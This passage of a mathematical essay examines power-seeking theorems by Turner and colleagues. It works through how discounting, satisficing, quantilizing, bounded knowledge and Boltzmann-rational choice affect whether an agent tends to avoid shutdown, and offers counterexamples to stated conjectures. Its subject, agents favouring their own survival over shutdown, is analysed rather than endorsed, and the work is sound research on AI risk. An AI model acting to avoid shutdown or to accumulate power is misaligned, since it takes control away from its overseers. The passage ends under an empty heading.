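Seventeen arrangements move from "tie" to "favour shutdown". In each, shutdown has reward 1, and every state with reward 1 where the agent could settle lies behind an entrance with reward 0. Most arrangements in this orbit still favour survival, but the ratio of 35 to 21 is well short of 3 to 1. Turner and Tadepalli also suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it average-optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. An estimate like that for average reward doesn't carry over to a discounting agent.

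### Routes that merge at γ = 1

Raising γ to 1 can also change the number of options. Suppose the agent can enter shutdown directly or move to any of ten transit states, all of which lead to the same final state. For γ strictly between 0 and 1, each route through a transit state gives a different lottery, (1 − γ) e(transit i) + γ e(final), so there are eleven lotteries including shutdown. An agent that picks a lottery uniformly at random survives with probability 10/11, even at γ = 0.999999. At γ = 1 all ten routes give e(final), so only two lotteries are left and the same agent survives with probability 1/2.

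The merging happens because Turner and colleagues define the recurrent state distributions as a set, which contains each distribution only once, however many policies lead to it. Duplicates don't change which option is best, so the merging doesn't affect a maximizer. But it does affect rules that respond to the number of options, and the generalized theorem was meant to cover many such rules.

In this example the limit understates the probability of survival just below γ = 1, but it can also overstate it. Suppose ten corridors lead to shutdown and two other final states have one corridor each. At γ = 1 there are three lotteries, the shutdown lottery and two copies of it. Theorem A.13 then gives a 2-to-1 tendency to survive for every decision rule that depends only on expected utilities, and the uniform chooser survives with probability 2/3. For γ strictly between 0 and 1 there are twelve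 lotteries, ten of which end in shutdown. The uniform chooser then survives with probability 1/6 whatever the reward function, so shutdown is more likely for every reward function in every orbit.

Which count is correct depends on how the agent chooses. An agent that picks a destination and then works out how to get there behaves like the three-lottery chooser, while one that picks a route behaves like the twelve-lottery chooser. The theorem takes the list of options as given. Setting γ = 1 in a decision process shortens that list, so anyone applying the theorem has to ask whether the agent actually chooses from the shorter list.

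### Branches that match in timing

The result holds at every γ when the branches match step for step. The simplest way to ensure this is to remove the transit state, so that shutdown and all k final states are one step from the start. The lotteries are then e(shutdown) and e(final 1), …, e(final k) at every γ, so the k copies exist.

Delays are harmless if every branch has the same one. Put a corridor before shutdown, and give each final state a transit state of its own:

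shutdown: (1 − γ) e(corridor) + γ e(shutdown)

survival in final state i: (1 − γ) e(transit i) + γ e(final i)

Swapping the corridor with transit state i, and shutdown with final state i, turns the shutdown lottery into the i-th survival lottery. The swap leaves the other survival lotteries and the option set as a whole unchanged. Theorem A.13 therefore applies to satisficers and random choosers as well as maximizers, with n = k at every γ.

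Giving the branches equal delays is not always enough. If all k final states share a single transit state, exchanging that state with the corridor would also reroute the other survival plans through the corridor. This changes the option set, so Theorem A.13 doesn't apply. For optimal agents, Proposition 6.9 still gives a bare majority for survival at every γ, but the k-to-1 ratio no longer holds. Suppose again that every state has reward 1 except for one with 0. A bad corridor or a bad shutdown state favours survival, a bad transit state favours shutdown, and everything else is a tie if k is at least 2. The ratio is then two to one for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, regardless of k.

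Turner and colleagues require the same permutation to match the branches at every γ. This excludes matches that hold only at particular values. At γ = 0.5, for example, one step in the transit state has the same weight as the whole stay in the final state, so exchanging those two states leaves the survival lottery unchanged, but at γ = 0.6 the same exchange alters it.

A fixed deadline also makes every outcome arrive at the same time. In their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent that cares only about what is on the screen at step 1,000. A discount factor would multiply the value of every outcome by the same γ^1000, which wouldn't change how the outcomes rank. Far more screens are possible if the agent has left the first room than if it has stayed. Turner and Tadepalli show that such a maximizer tends to leave by a ratio of n to 1, where n is the number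 of screens possible after leaving divided by the number possible after staying, rounded down.

The deadline partly replaces γ, though. If the deadline came before the agent could leave the first room, no "left" screens would be possible and the tendency would disappear.

Shutdown rarely matches its alternatives in this way because it is usually one of the quickest outcomes for an agent to reach, while most of what the agent could achieve by staying on takes many steps.

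### What continuity can and cannot rescue

Part of the average-reward result carries over by continuity to a γ close to 1, such as 0.9999. Turner and colleagues prove that each rescaled visit distribution changes continuously with γ, all the way up to 1. So for any one reward function without a tie, a high enough γ gives the same choice as average reward.

This extends to whole orbits because an orbit has finitely many members. If survival and shutdown don't tie on average reward for any member of an orbit, then above some discount factor an optimal agent makes the same choice for each member as an agent maximizing average reward would, and the k-to-1 ratio holds in that orbit. In the nine-state example, a discount factor of 0.9999 is high enough but 0.99 is not. As with single reward functions, no discount factor below 1 is high enough for every orbit.

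If there are ties, continuity doesn't determine what "optimal at γ = 1" means. Turner and colleagues show that, for any single reward function, the set of optimal policies changes only finitely many times as γ rises. The set therefore stops changing before γ reaches 1, and one of their definitions uses this final set as the optimal policies at γ = 1. Average-optimality is weaker. In the one-bad-state example with the 0 on a transit state, surviving and shutting down are both average-optimal, but only shutting down is in the final set. Proposition 6.9 uses the final set and the shutdown corollary uses average-optimality, so the two results describe different agents even though both appear to be about γ = 1.

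Letting γ approach 1 causes fewer problems for probabilities than for counts over all orbits. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any probability distribution over reward functions, the probability that a given option is optimal converges as γ approaches 1. If the rewards are independent draws from a continuous distribution, exact ties have probability zero, and the limit is the probability that the option is optimal under average reward.

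The longer the delay before the final states, the closer γ must be to 1. With m transit states and uniform rewards, the fork formula becomes (1 − γ^m)/2 + γ^m k/(k + 1). For nine final states behind ten transit states, survival is optimal with probability 0.86 at γ = 0.99 and 0.64 at γ = 0.9, compared with 0.9 in the limit as γ approaches 1. In the original fork, which has one transit state, the probability is already 0.86 at γ = 0.9.

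When routes merge, continuity does not prevent a jump in a rule that depends on the number of distinct lotteries. Each of the ten lotteries moves smoothly towards e(final) as γ approaches 1, but the number of distinct lotteries stays at eleven until γ reaches 1, when it drops to two.

### The convergence conjecture

Turner and Tadepalli raise a more general version of the same question, about a sequence of decision rules p₁, p₂, p₃, … that converges, for each parameter separately, to a rule p with an n-to-1 tendency. They expect that "under rather mild conditions" every rule beyond some point in the sequence also has the tendency, but they don't state the conditions or offer a proof.

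Their example is value iteration, an algorithm that finds an optimal policy. It starts with a guess at the value of every state. In each sweep, it replaces each guess with the state's reward plus γ times the value of the best next state. After enough sweeps, the starting guesses stop affecting the result and the policy becomes optimal. If the conjecture is true, value iteration would already tend to produce power-seeking policies after some finite number of sweeps, even from a random start.

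The conjecture is false without some condition. The fair-coin agent, which chooses A and B with probability 1/2 each, satisfies the n-to-1 inequality for every n. The rules p_t, which choose A with probability 1/2 + 1/(t + 2) and B otherwise, converge to the fair-coin agent, yet each favours A for every parameter.

Ruling out ties isn't enough, and discounting provides a counterexample. In the nine-state environment, let p_t be optimal choice at discount factor 1 − 1/(t + 1), restricted to reward functions that give all nine states different rewards. For each such reward function, the choice between survival and shutdown eventually agrees with average reward, so the sequence converges. The limit has a 2-to-1 tendency to survive and no ties between the two options. But every p_t has a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, so in some orbit it favours shutdown more often than survival.

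A weaker version, which treats one orbit at a time, is easy to prove. If the limiting rule has no ties in an orbit, each member's strict preference appears in the sequence after some point and stays there. The orbit is finite, so one of those points comes last, and from there on the whole orbit has the tendency. But that last point can differ between orbits, and there may be no single point after which all orbits have the tendency.

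Value iteration has the same problem. In the fork, suppose the initial guess is 1 for shutdown and 0 for every other state. After t sweeps, this guess still gives shutdown an advantage of γ^t. If the rewards in an orbit are all nonnegative and small enough, the difference in returns is smaller than this advantage, and the algorithm chooses shutdown for every member of the orbit. More sweeps shrink the set of orbits where this happens but never empty it.

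The conjecture still appears to be open, and it is hard to say what would settle it because its conditions are unspecified. Thorstad observes that most later power-seeking theorems build on the 2021 model. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), for example, restates the retargetability conditions for a finite decision process with a discount rate γ. Those conditions concern the agent's actual choices, so copies are only one way to meet them. For an agent with γ below 1 in an environment without copies, someone has to check the conditions for that agent's decision rule.

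## Satisficers, quantilizers and other bounded choosers

In Proposition A.11, Turner and Tadepalli apply Theorem A.13 to three decision rules that fall short of maximizing and are simple enough to check by hand.

- A satisficer has a threshold t and picks uniformly at random among the plans whose expected utility is at least t.
- A quantilizer ranks the plans by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. In the proposition its base distribution, the distribution it samples from, is uniform over plans.
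- A best-of-several chooser draws a fixed number of plans uniformly at random, possibly repeating some, and takes the best of them.

Under the theorem's conditions, each rule has an n-to-1 tendency towards B over A, for any threshold, any q and any number of draws.

### Pac-Man at threshold 3

Suppose a satisficer with a threshold of 3 chooses among the three Pac-Man endings again, with utilities 10, 5 and 0 assigned in some order. The endings worth 10 and 5 always pass. In two of the six assignments, death is worth 0, so both fruits pass and the agent survives for certain. In the other four, death and one fruit pass, and the agent picks each with probability 1/2. So two assignments favour survival, four are ties and none favours death.

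In Turner and Tadepalli's tables, two-thirds of the permutations strictly favour survival for the maximizer, the minimizer and the Boltzmann chooser, but only one third do for the satisficer. In the caption, they mistakenly write that the figure is two-thirds for all four rules.

The proposition still holds despite the slip because an orbit-level tendency does not count ties. It requires at least twice as many assignments to favour survival as favour death, and here two favour survival and none favour death. When there is only one way to die, a satisficer favours death only if no other ending meets its threshold, and at a threshold of 3 at least one fruit always does.

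The next table gives the probability of death under five rules, according to what death is worth.

| Rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Best of two draws | 5/9 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Uniform choice | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

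The average death rate is the same in every row, as it must be for rules that depend only on expected utility. Making the agent less ambitious spreads its deaths over more goals.

With more options, a weak chooser's goal can have very little effect on its choice. Suppose an agent chooses among shutdown and nine other final states by drawing six times at random, with replacement, and taking the best state drawn. Even if shutdown has the highest reward, the agent draws it at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^6, or about 0.47. The agent is therefore more likely to survive than to shut down under every reward function. With seven draws, the probability rises to about 0.52, so an agent that ranks shutdown highest is more likely than not to choose it.

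### How discounting moves the threshold

The quantilizer and the best-of-several chooser use returns only to rank plans, so multiplying every return by the same positive number doesn't affect their choices. A satisficer compares returns with a fixed threshold, and the size of a discounted return depends heavily on γ.

If every reward lies between 0.1 and 1, every return lies between 0.1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ). An unnormalized threshold of 5 then amounts to a required reward per step of 5(1 − γ):

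| γ | Lowest possible return | Highest possible return | Required reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 0.98 | 5 | 50 | 0.1 |

When γ is at most 0.8, no plan can exceed the threshold, and a plan can equal it only at γ = 0.8, by earning the maximum reward at every step. When γ is at least 0.98, every plan meets the threshold, so the satisficer chooses uniformly among them. In the fork example with nine final states, it then survives with probability 9/10 whatever the rewards are, although for γ below 1 the fork contains no copies and Proposition A.11 doesn't apply. The farsighted satisficer survives because its standard has become so easy to meet that its goal no longer affects the choice.

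At the other end, where no option passes, Turner and Tadepalli assign every option probability 0. Every comparison is then a tie, which satisfies the inequality but doesn't specify what the agent does. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes a satisficing rule that picks an action at random in this situation. If we apply that rule to whole plans, the agent chooses uniformly at random below γ = 0.8 as well as above 0.98, so its goal affects its choice only between those values.

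A threshold on normalized return removes this effect, because the required reward per step no longer depends on γ. Discounting then works as it does for a maximizer, by setting how much the transit state counts. Take the fork with nine final states, rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a normalized threshold of 0.5, and returns counted from the step after the start. At γ = 0.5, if the transit state is worth x, each survival plan passes with probability x. If m of them pass and shutdown does too, the agent shuts down with probability 1/(m + 1). Averaging over x gives a probability of 0.146 for shutdown, 0.804 for survival and 0.05 that nothing passes. Leaving out the cases where nothing passes, the same calculation at other discount factors gives:

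| γ | Maximizer survives | Satisficer survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Below γ = 1, the satisficer is more likely to survive than the maximizer. When the transit state is good, most of the nine survival plans are acceptable at once, and they outnumber the one shutdown plan. The maximizer doesn't benefit from having several acceptable plans, since it chooses only the best one.

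Satisficing also undoes the reversal in the example with one bad state, giving the agent a much stronger tendency to survive than an optimal agent has. In that example, ten transit states made an optimal agent favour shutdown ten times as often as survival, despite a thousand final states and a γ of 0.999999. A loss of a millionth is too small to affect a satisficer with a normalized threshold of 0.9, which survives with probability at least 0.999 in all 1,012 members.

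### Satisficers that do not choose at random

The uniform draw is a modelling choice. Turner and Tadepalli credit satisficing to Herbert Simon's work of 1956. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* gives the standard description of it as a search, in which the agent tries options until it finds one above its aspiration level, then stops looking and keeps choosing that one. This saves the effort of examining every option.

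The order of the search then matters. If the agent examines plans in random order, the first acceptable one is equally likely to be any of them, and the searcher behaves exactly like the satisficer of Proposition A.11. An agent that starts with the plans that are quickest to carry out will probably look at shutdown early. At threshold 3, the Pac-Man orbit divides as follows:

| How the agent picks among acceptable endings | Favour survival | Favour death | Tie |
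|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Death first | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Death last | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |

All four agents consider the same endings good enough. The second is a satisficer that shuts down whenever shutdown is good enough. It is not retargetable, because a retargeting permutation would have to map the four fatal assignments to four different surviving ones, and there are only two.

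Raising the threshold does not fix this. At threshold 7, the orbit of 10, 5 and 0 favours survival by four to two, but the orbit of 10, 8 and 0 fails in the same way because two of its utilities are above the threshold. For any threshold, some orbits have most of their utilities above it, and the definition of retargetability covers every orbit.

In the fork, this agent shuts down in the fraction of the orbit where shutdown's reward passes the threshold. If six of an orbit's ten different rewards pass, it shuts down in six tenths of the orbit, regardless of how many of the ten states are transit states and how many are final. With a normalized threshold, the discount factor has no effect either, because the normalized return of shutdown is just its reward. With the unnormalized threshold of 5, the agent always shuts down once γ reaches 0.98, the same value at which the random satisficer begins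 to survive nine times in ten.

This rule escapes Theorem A.13 because it treats one outcome differently from the rest, so its choice depends on more than expected utilities. Whether designers would build such a rule is a separate question. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. He asks what agents will do given the choices designers actually make, and says that anyone who thinks good choices are too hard must argue for that claim. Some proposed designs choose deliberately among acceptable plans. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the agent first aims to bring the expected total within a target set, then uses performance and safety criteria to choose among the ways of doing so. A safety criterion that favours shutdown would produce the second row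 of the table, and a performance criterion could produce the fourth.

### Quantilizers and their base distributions

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximizers, but their safety depends largely on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a heap of apples. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very likely to be safe, even though nobody has checked any particular apple. The argument requires a mostly sound heap, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. One answer, in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, is to sample from a suitably conditioned generative model. If the base distribution is instead uniform over everything the agent could bring about, and most of those outcomes require the agent to stay on, a random draw will probably require it too.

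Suppose the base distribution gives death probability 0.8 and each fruit 0.1, perhaps because it imitates an operator who usually switches the machine off. With utilities 10, 5 and 0, the result depends on q:

| Fraction q | Favour survival | Favour death |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 4 | 2 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| Above 0.4 | 0 | 6 |

When q is large, the agent mostly does what the base distribution does. As q falls, it selects more strongly for high utility, and at 0.1 or below it is a maximizer and tends to survive as one. *Embedded Agency* warns of the same trade-off, in which raising the accepted level of risk seems to improve performance while increasing danger, until a failure that may be sudden. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes, more pessimistically, that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

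Turner and Tadepalli suspect that their result doesn't require a uniform base distribution. Their Conjecture B.13 extends it to any base distribution that makes every plan in B at least as probable as every plan in A. The conjecture puts no restriction on other plans the agent might have, and a small example shows that this makes it false as stated.

Let the agent have four plans: certain death, the certain cherry, a coin flip between death and the apple, and a coin flip between the cherry and the apple. Exchanging death and the cherry swaps the first two plans and the last two, so it leaves the option set unchanged. Let A be certain death and B the certain cherry, so that B contains one copy of A. The base probabilities are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 in that order. A and B have equal probability, as the conjecture allows. With q = 1/2 and utilities 10, 9 and 0:

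| Death | Cherry | Apple | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0 | 10 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Two assignments favour certain death and only one favours the certain cherry, which contradicts the conjecture that at least as many would favour the cherry. The last two rows account for the difference. When the apple is best and death is second, the coin flip that ranks above death has probability 0.1, so the top half also includes death. In the mirror case, the coin flip that ranks above the cherry has probability 0.7, so it fills the top half and excludes the cherry.

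The obvious repair is to require the base distribution to give mirror-image plans outside A and B the same probability. This is enough when A and B contain one plan each. Swapping the two plans then puts one that is at least as probable in A's old position, and the plans outside A and B that rank above it have the same total probability as before.

### Agents that know only some of the routes

So far we have assumed that every agent knows how to carry out every plan. Turner and colleagues drop this assumption in an appendix. They note that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery.

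Their example has 10^(10^10) actions. At the start, half of them lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. On the right, two of the three terminal states can be reached by only one action each, and all the other actions lead to the third. An agent that learns by trying actions at random soon finds both states on the left and the third state on the right, but it will almost certainly never find the other two.

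Turner and colleagues describe such an agent with a function pol, which takes a reward function and a discount factor and returns, informally, the best policy the agent knows about. Suboptimal POWER is POWER calculated with that policy instead of an optimal one.

For rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the two measures disagree about which way to go:

| | POWER on the left | POWER on the right |
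|---|---|---|
| Optimal agent | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Agent that knows the three easy states | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Discounting doesn't affect these values, because each terminal state is one step away from its side's entrance. The bounded agent gains power by going left, where it knows how to act. Under average reward it goes left with probability 2/3, since two of the three states it can aim for are on the left, while an optimal agent goes left with probability 2/5. The bounded agent can also gain power by learning, without moving. At γ = 1, its POWER at the start rises from 1/2 when it acts at random to 3/4 when it knows the three easy states and 5/6 when it knows all five.

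In the fork, the agent's chance of survival therefore depends on how many final states it can deliberately reach. Under average reward, an agent that knows how to reach j of the k final states survives with probability j/(j + 1). If it knows how to reach only one, it is equally likely to survive or not, however many others exist.

### What the uniform draw contributes

Suppose staying on in the fork leads to one of nine final states, and every plan, including shutdown, passes the threshold. A satisficer that picks a plan uniformly at random survives with probability 9/10. One that picks its first move uniformly at random survives with probability 1/2, and one that considers shutdown first never survives. The threshold, the discount factor and the rewards are the same in all three cases, so mild ambition cannot explain the difference. Much of the satisficer's tendency to survive comes from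 drawing uniformly from a list of plans that mostly involve staying on.

The best reply is that the tendency does not depend on a uniform draw. A maximizer has it under average reward without any randomness. When the required copies exist, so does every rule that depends only on expected utility. The shutdown-first agent avoids it because a designer singled out shutdown, which an ordinary task gives an agent no reason to do. If shutdown is good enough, this agent also switches itself off before doing any work, so its operators will raise the threshold or restart it until it does something useful. Once shutdown is no longer good enough, even this agent stays on.

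This is a good reason to expect useful satisficers to avoid immediate shutdown, but it doesn't depend on counting permutations. If the task rules out shutdown, one acceptable final state is enough to keep the agent running, and having more makes no difference.

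## Boltzmann-rational choice over outcomes and over actions

Unlike a satisficer, which treats all plans above its threshold alike, a Boltzmann-rational agent is more likely to pick better options but never rules any out. It picks each option with probability proportional to exp(value/T), where the temperature T sets the amount of randomness. If one option is worth T more than another, the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to pick it. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) describes this as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning.

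An "option" can be a whole plan or a single action, so two different rules share the name:

outcome rule: probability of a plan ∝ exp(return of the plan / T)

action rule: probability of an action ∝ exp(Q / T)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and Q is the best return available after taking the action. The agent chooses once among complete plans under the outcome rule, whereas it chooses again at every step under the action rule.

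Turner and Tadepalli use the outcome rule. For it they cite *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), which uses a version of the action rule to model how people infer a moving figure's goal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) also defines the Boltzmann-rational policy over actions, but replaces Q with the action's advantage, which is Q minus the best Q in that state. This is the same rule, because subtracting the same number from every Q in a state doesn't change the probabilities.

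The two rules can assign different probabilities even when every option is equally good. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. Weighting whole routes gives each a probability of 1/3. Weighting actions gives 1/2 to the route with its own first turn and 1/4 to each of the other two.

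*A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has a similar example with unequal rewards. The first action leads to two endings worth 1, the second to one ending worth 1, and the third to one ending worth 0. At very high temperature, a policy that weights whole paths takes these actions with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, while the action rule gives each 1/3. At very low temperature, the path-weighting policy gives 2/3, 1/3 and 0, while the action rule gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

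### What Proposition A.11 proves

Proposition A.11 covers the outcome rule as well as satisficers and quantilizers. Under the same conditions on copies, the rule has an n-to-1 tendency towards B over A at every temperature above 0.

Turner and Tadepalli calculate the choice probabilities at T = 1 in the Pac-Man example with utilities 10, 5 and 0. The agent dies with probability 0.993 when death is worth 10, 0.007 when it is worth 5, and almost never when it is worth 0. The count is therefore the same as for a maximizer.

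When death is worth 10, it is more likely than survival only if exp(10/T) is greater than exp(5/T) + 1, which requires T to be below about 10.4. At higher temperatures, all six assignments favour survival. The average probability of death across the six assignments is 1/3 at every temperature. As T rises, the main influence on whether the agent dies shifts from its goal to the number of endings.

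### The fork under both rules

The fork example, with its k final states, contains no copies of the shutdown option for γ strictly between 0 and 1, so we have to calculate the probabilities directly. Let S be the reward of shutdown and Gᵢ the normalized return of surviving and settling in final state i:

Gᵢ = (1 − γ) × R(transit) + γ × R(final i)

Let G be the highest of these. The two rules give:

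outcome rule: probability of survival = Σ exp(Gᵢ/T) / (exp(S/T) + Σ exp(Gᵢ/T))

action rule: probability of survival = 1 / (1 + exp((S − G)/T))

As T falls to 0, both rules approach the optimal agent's choice, except where there are ties. As T rises, every weight approaches 1. The probability of survival then approaches k/(k + 1) under the outcome rule, for every γ except 0, where the k survival plans merge into one. Under the action rule it approaches 1/2, because one of the two actions is fatal.

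Suppose there are nine final states, shutdown has reward 1 and every other state has 0.8. Shutdown is then optimal at every γ, and the probability of survival is:

| T | Outcome rule | Action rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Very high | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Under the outcome rule, the agent is more likely to survive than not once T exceeds 0.2/ln 9, or about 0.09, even though its goal favours shutdown. Under the action rule, this happens at no value of T, because the probability of survival is above 1/2 exactly when G is greater than S, which is when survival is optimal.

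The action rule therefore has the same orbit count as an optimal agent with the same γ, at every temperature. If the optimal agent has a nine-to-one tendency to survive, so does an agent that uses the action rule with T = 100. But the count does not measure how strongly an agent favors one action over another. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent with T = 100 survives with a probability between 0.4975 and 0.5025.

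The exact match depends on defining Q as the best return available. Baker and colleagues instead use the return the agent would get if it kept choosing noisily, so later mistakes lower the value of surviving. As T rises, the agent comes to compare shutdown with the average final state rather than the best one. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, survival then has the higher Q only half the time, for every k and every γ.

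Even a little noise of this kind can reverse a count. Suppose γ = 1 and every state has reward 1 except one final state, which has reward 0. If that state isn't shutdown, an optimal agent is indifferent between surviving and shutting down, but an agent that expects to occasionally enter the zero-reward state prefers shutdown. So k members of the orbit now favour shutdown, and only the one that gives shutdown reward 0 favours survival.

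The outcome rule has a different weakness. It counts near-identical plans separately. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Together, the paraphrases get about 91 percent of the probability. Similarly, if survival can lead to nine final states that differ only trivially, and each is as good as shutdown, survival gets a probability of 9/10.

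One remedy that Pitis discusses is the nested logit model, which puts similar options into groups and uses one temperature for choosing between groups and another for choosing within them. At the fork, all the survival plans form one group and shutdown forms another. Setting the two temperatures equal gives the outcome rule. As the temperature within groups falls to 0, only the best survival plan counts, which gives the action rule. In between, if there are nine survival plans, each as good as shutdown, and the temperature between groups is twice the temperature within them, survival has probability 3/4.

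### Effective temperature

So far the returns have been normalized. An unnormalized return is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), so

exp(unnormalized return / T) = exp(normalized return / (T(1 − γ)))

An agent that applies temperature T to unnormalized returns behaves as if it applied temperature T(1 − γ) to normalized ones. At T = 1, the effective temperature is 0.5 for γ = 0.5, 0.1 for γ = 0.9 and 0.01 for γ = 0.99. Raising γ with T fixed therefore makes the agent's choices less noisy.

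This is an instance of Pitis's more general point about reward scale. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on choices as dividing the temperature T by 10, so a temperature is meaningful only relative to the reward scale. For the same reason, claims about how γ affects a noisy agent depend on whether its returns are normalized.

In the example above, shutdown has reward 1 and everything else has reward 0.8. An agent with T = 1 and unnormalized returns, counted from the step after the start, moves up the table as γ rises. Under the outcome rule, it survives with probability 0.86 at γ = 0.5, 0.55 at γ = 0.9 and almost 0 at γ = 0.99. Its goal favours shutdown at every γ, but at low γ its choices are too noisy for the goal to have much effect, so greater farsightedness makes shutdown more likely.

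Raising γ can change behaviour in two ways. It gives more weight to the final states, which can change the best option, and with unnormalized returns it makes the agent choose the best option more reliably. Isolating the first effect requires holding T(1 − γ) fixed.

### Repeated exposure to shutdown

In the fork, the agent has only one chance to shut down. Suppose instead that it is in a good state where it can stay indefinitely or shut down at any step. If it shuts down, it receives δ = 0.1 less reward at every later step. Staying is optimal for every γ above 0.

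Let the agent follow the action rule with T = 1 and unnormalized returns, counted from the current step. The loss begins one step after the choice, so Q is higher for staying than for shutting down by

γδ + γ²δ + γ³δ + … = γδ/(1 − γ)

This is 0.9 at γ = 0.9 and 9.9 at γ = 0.99. The probability of staying at any one step is 1/(1 + exp(−γδ/(1 − γ))), and the agent has to stay at every step to survive:

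| γ | Stays at one step | Survives 10 steps | Survives 100 steps | Average number of choices up to shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.711 | 0.03 | less than 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.870 | 0.25 | less than 10⁻⁶ | 7.7 |
| 0.98 | 0.993 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 135 |
| 0.99 | 0.99995 | 0.9995 | 0.995 | about 20,000 |

At γ = 0.9, the agent probably shuts down within a few steps, although at each step it is more likely to stay than to shut down. At γ = 0.99, it probably survives for thousands of steps. But if shutdown remains available, an agent with any fixed temperature above 0 eventually shuts down with probability 1.

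Almost all of this effect of γ comes from the effective temperature. With normalized returns and T = 1, the advantage of staying is only γδ, which is about 0.1 at both discount factors, so the agent's probability of surviving ten steps is about 0.002 in either case.

The outcome rule gives a very different result because the agent chooses only once, between staying forever and shutting down immediately. At γ = 0.9, with T = 1 and unnormalized returns, it chooses to stay with probability 0.71, so it is as likely to survive 100 steps as 10.

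The action rule uses the best return available, so at γ = 0.9 the agent values staying as if it would stay forever, even though on average it shuts down at about its fourth choice. In the version of Baker and colleagues, the agent accounts for the randomness in its own later choices, which lowers the value of staying. At γ = 0.9 it then stays at each step with probability 0.54 instead of 0.71.

At γ = 0.99 this version has more than one solution, so T and γ don't determine which agent results. An agent that expects to shut down soon places little value on staying, and stays with probability about 0.55. If it expects to last, it values staying highly and survives for about 19,000 steps on average. Both expectations are self-fulfilling. Value iteration finds the short-lived solution if every value starts at 0, and the long-lived one if it starts from the optimal values. Pitis proves that the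 solution is unique for a related rule that adds an entropy bonus to the return.

### The temperature at which survival returns

Noise over outcomes can also undo the reversal in the example where every state has reward 1 except one transit state with reward 0, which an optimal agent shuts down to avoid.

Put the bad state at position j in the row of transit states and use normalized returns. Shutdown is worth 1, and each of the k survival plans is worth 1 − (1 − γ)γ^(j−1). Under the outcome rule, survival is more likely than shutdown when

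k × exp(−(1 − γ)γ^(j−1)/T) > 1

or equivalently when

T > (1 − γ)γ^(j−1) / ln k

With a thousand final states and the bad state first in the row, this threshold is about 0.014 at γ = 0.9 and 0.00000014 at γ = 0.999999. Very little noise is enough when γ is close to 1, because the loss from the bad state is so small. The number of final states matters less because it enters through its logarithm, so going from a thousand to a million only halves the threshold. With a single final state, ln k is 0 and no temperature is high enough.

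A discount factor close to 1 doesn't help if the returns are unnormalized. The effective temperature T(1 − γ) then shrinks as fast as the loss does, and the condition becomes T > γ^(j−1)/ln k. With a thousand final states (k = 1000) and the bad state first (j = 1), T has to exceed about 0.14 at every γ.

The orbit count recovers at an even lower temperature than the individual choices do. An optimal agent is indifferent between survival and shutdown under most members of this orbit, and the outcome rule breaks these ties in favour of survival because there are many survival plans and only one shutdown plan. With ten transit states and a thousand final states, the rule favours survival under 1,002 members and shutdown under ten at temperatures arbitrarily close to 0.

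The nine-state orbit with all rewards different is a better test because it has no ties. At γ = 0.99, an optimal agent shuts down in more than half of the orbit's 362,880 members. Under the outcome rule with T = 0.025 and normalized returns, every member with a bad transit state favours survival. The only members that still favour shutdown are those in which one final state is bad and the other has a lower reward than shutdown. In total, 322,560 members favour survival and 40,320 favour shutdown, a ratio of eight to one.

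The action rule restores neither count. When a transit state is bad, shutting down has the higher Q-value, so the agent is more likely to choose it at every temperature. At γ = 0.999999 and T = 0.0001, the agent survives with probability at least 0.497, but this still counts as a preference for shutdown.

### Which rule agents follow

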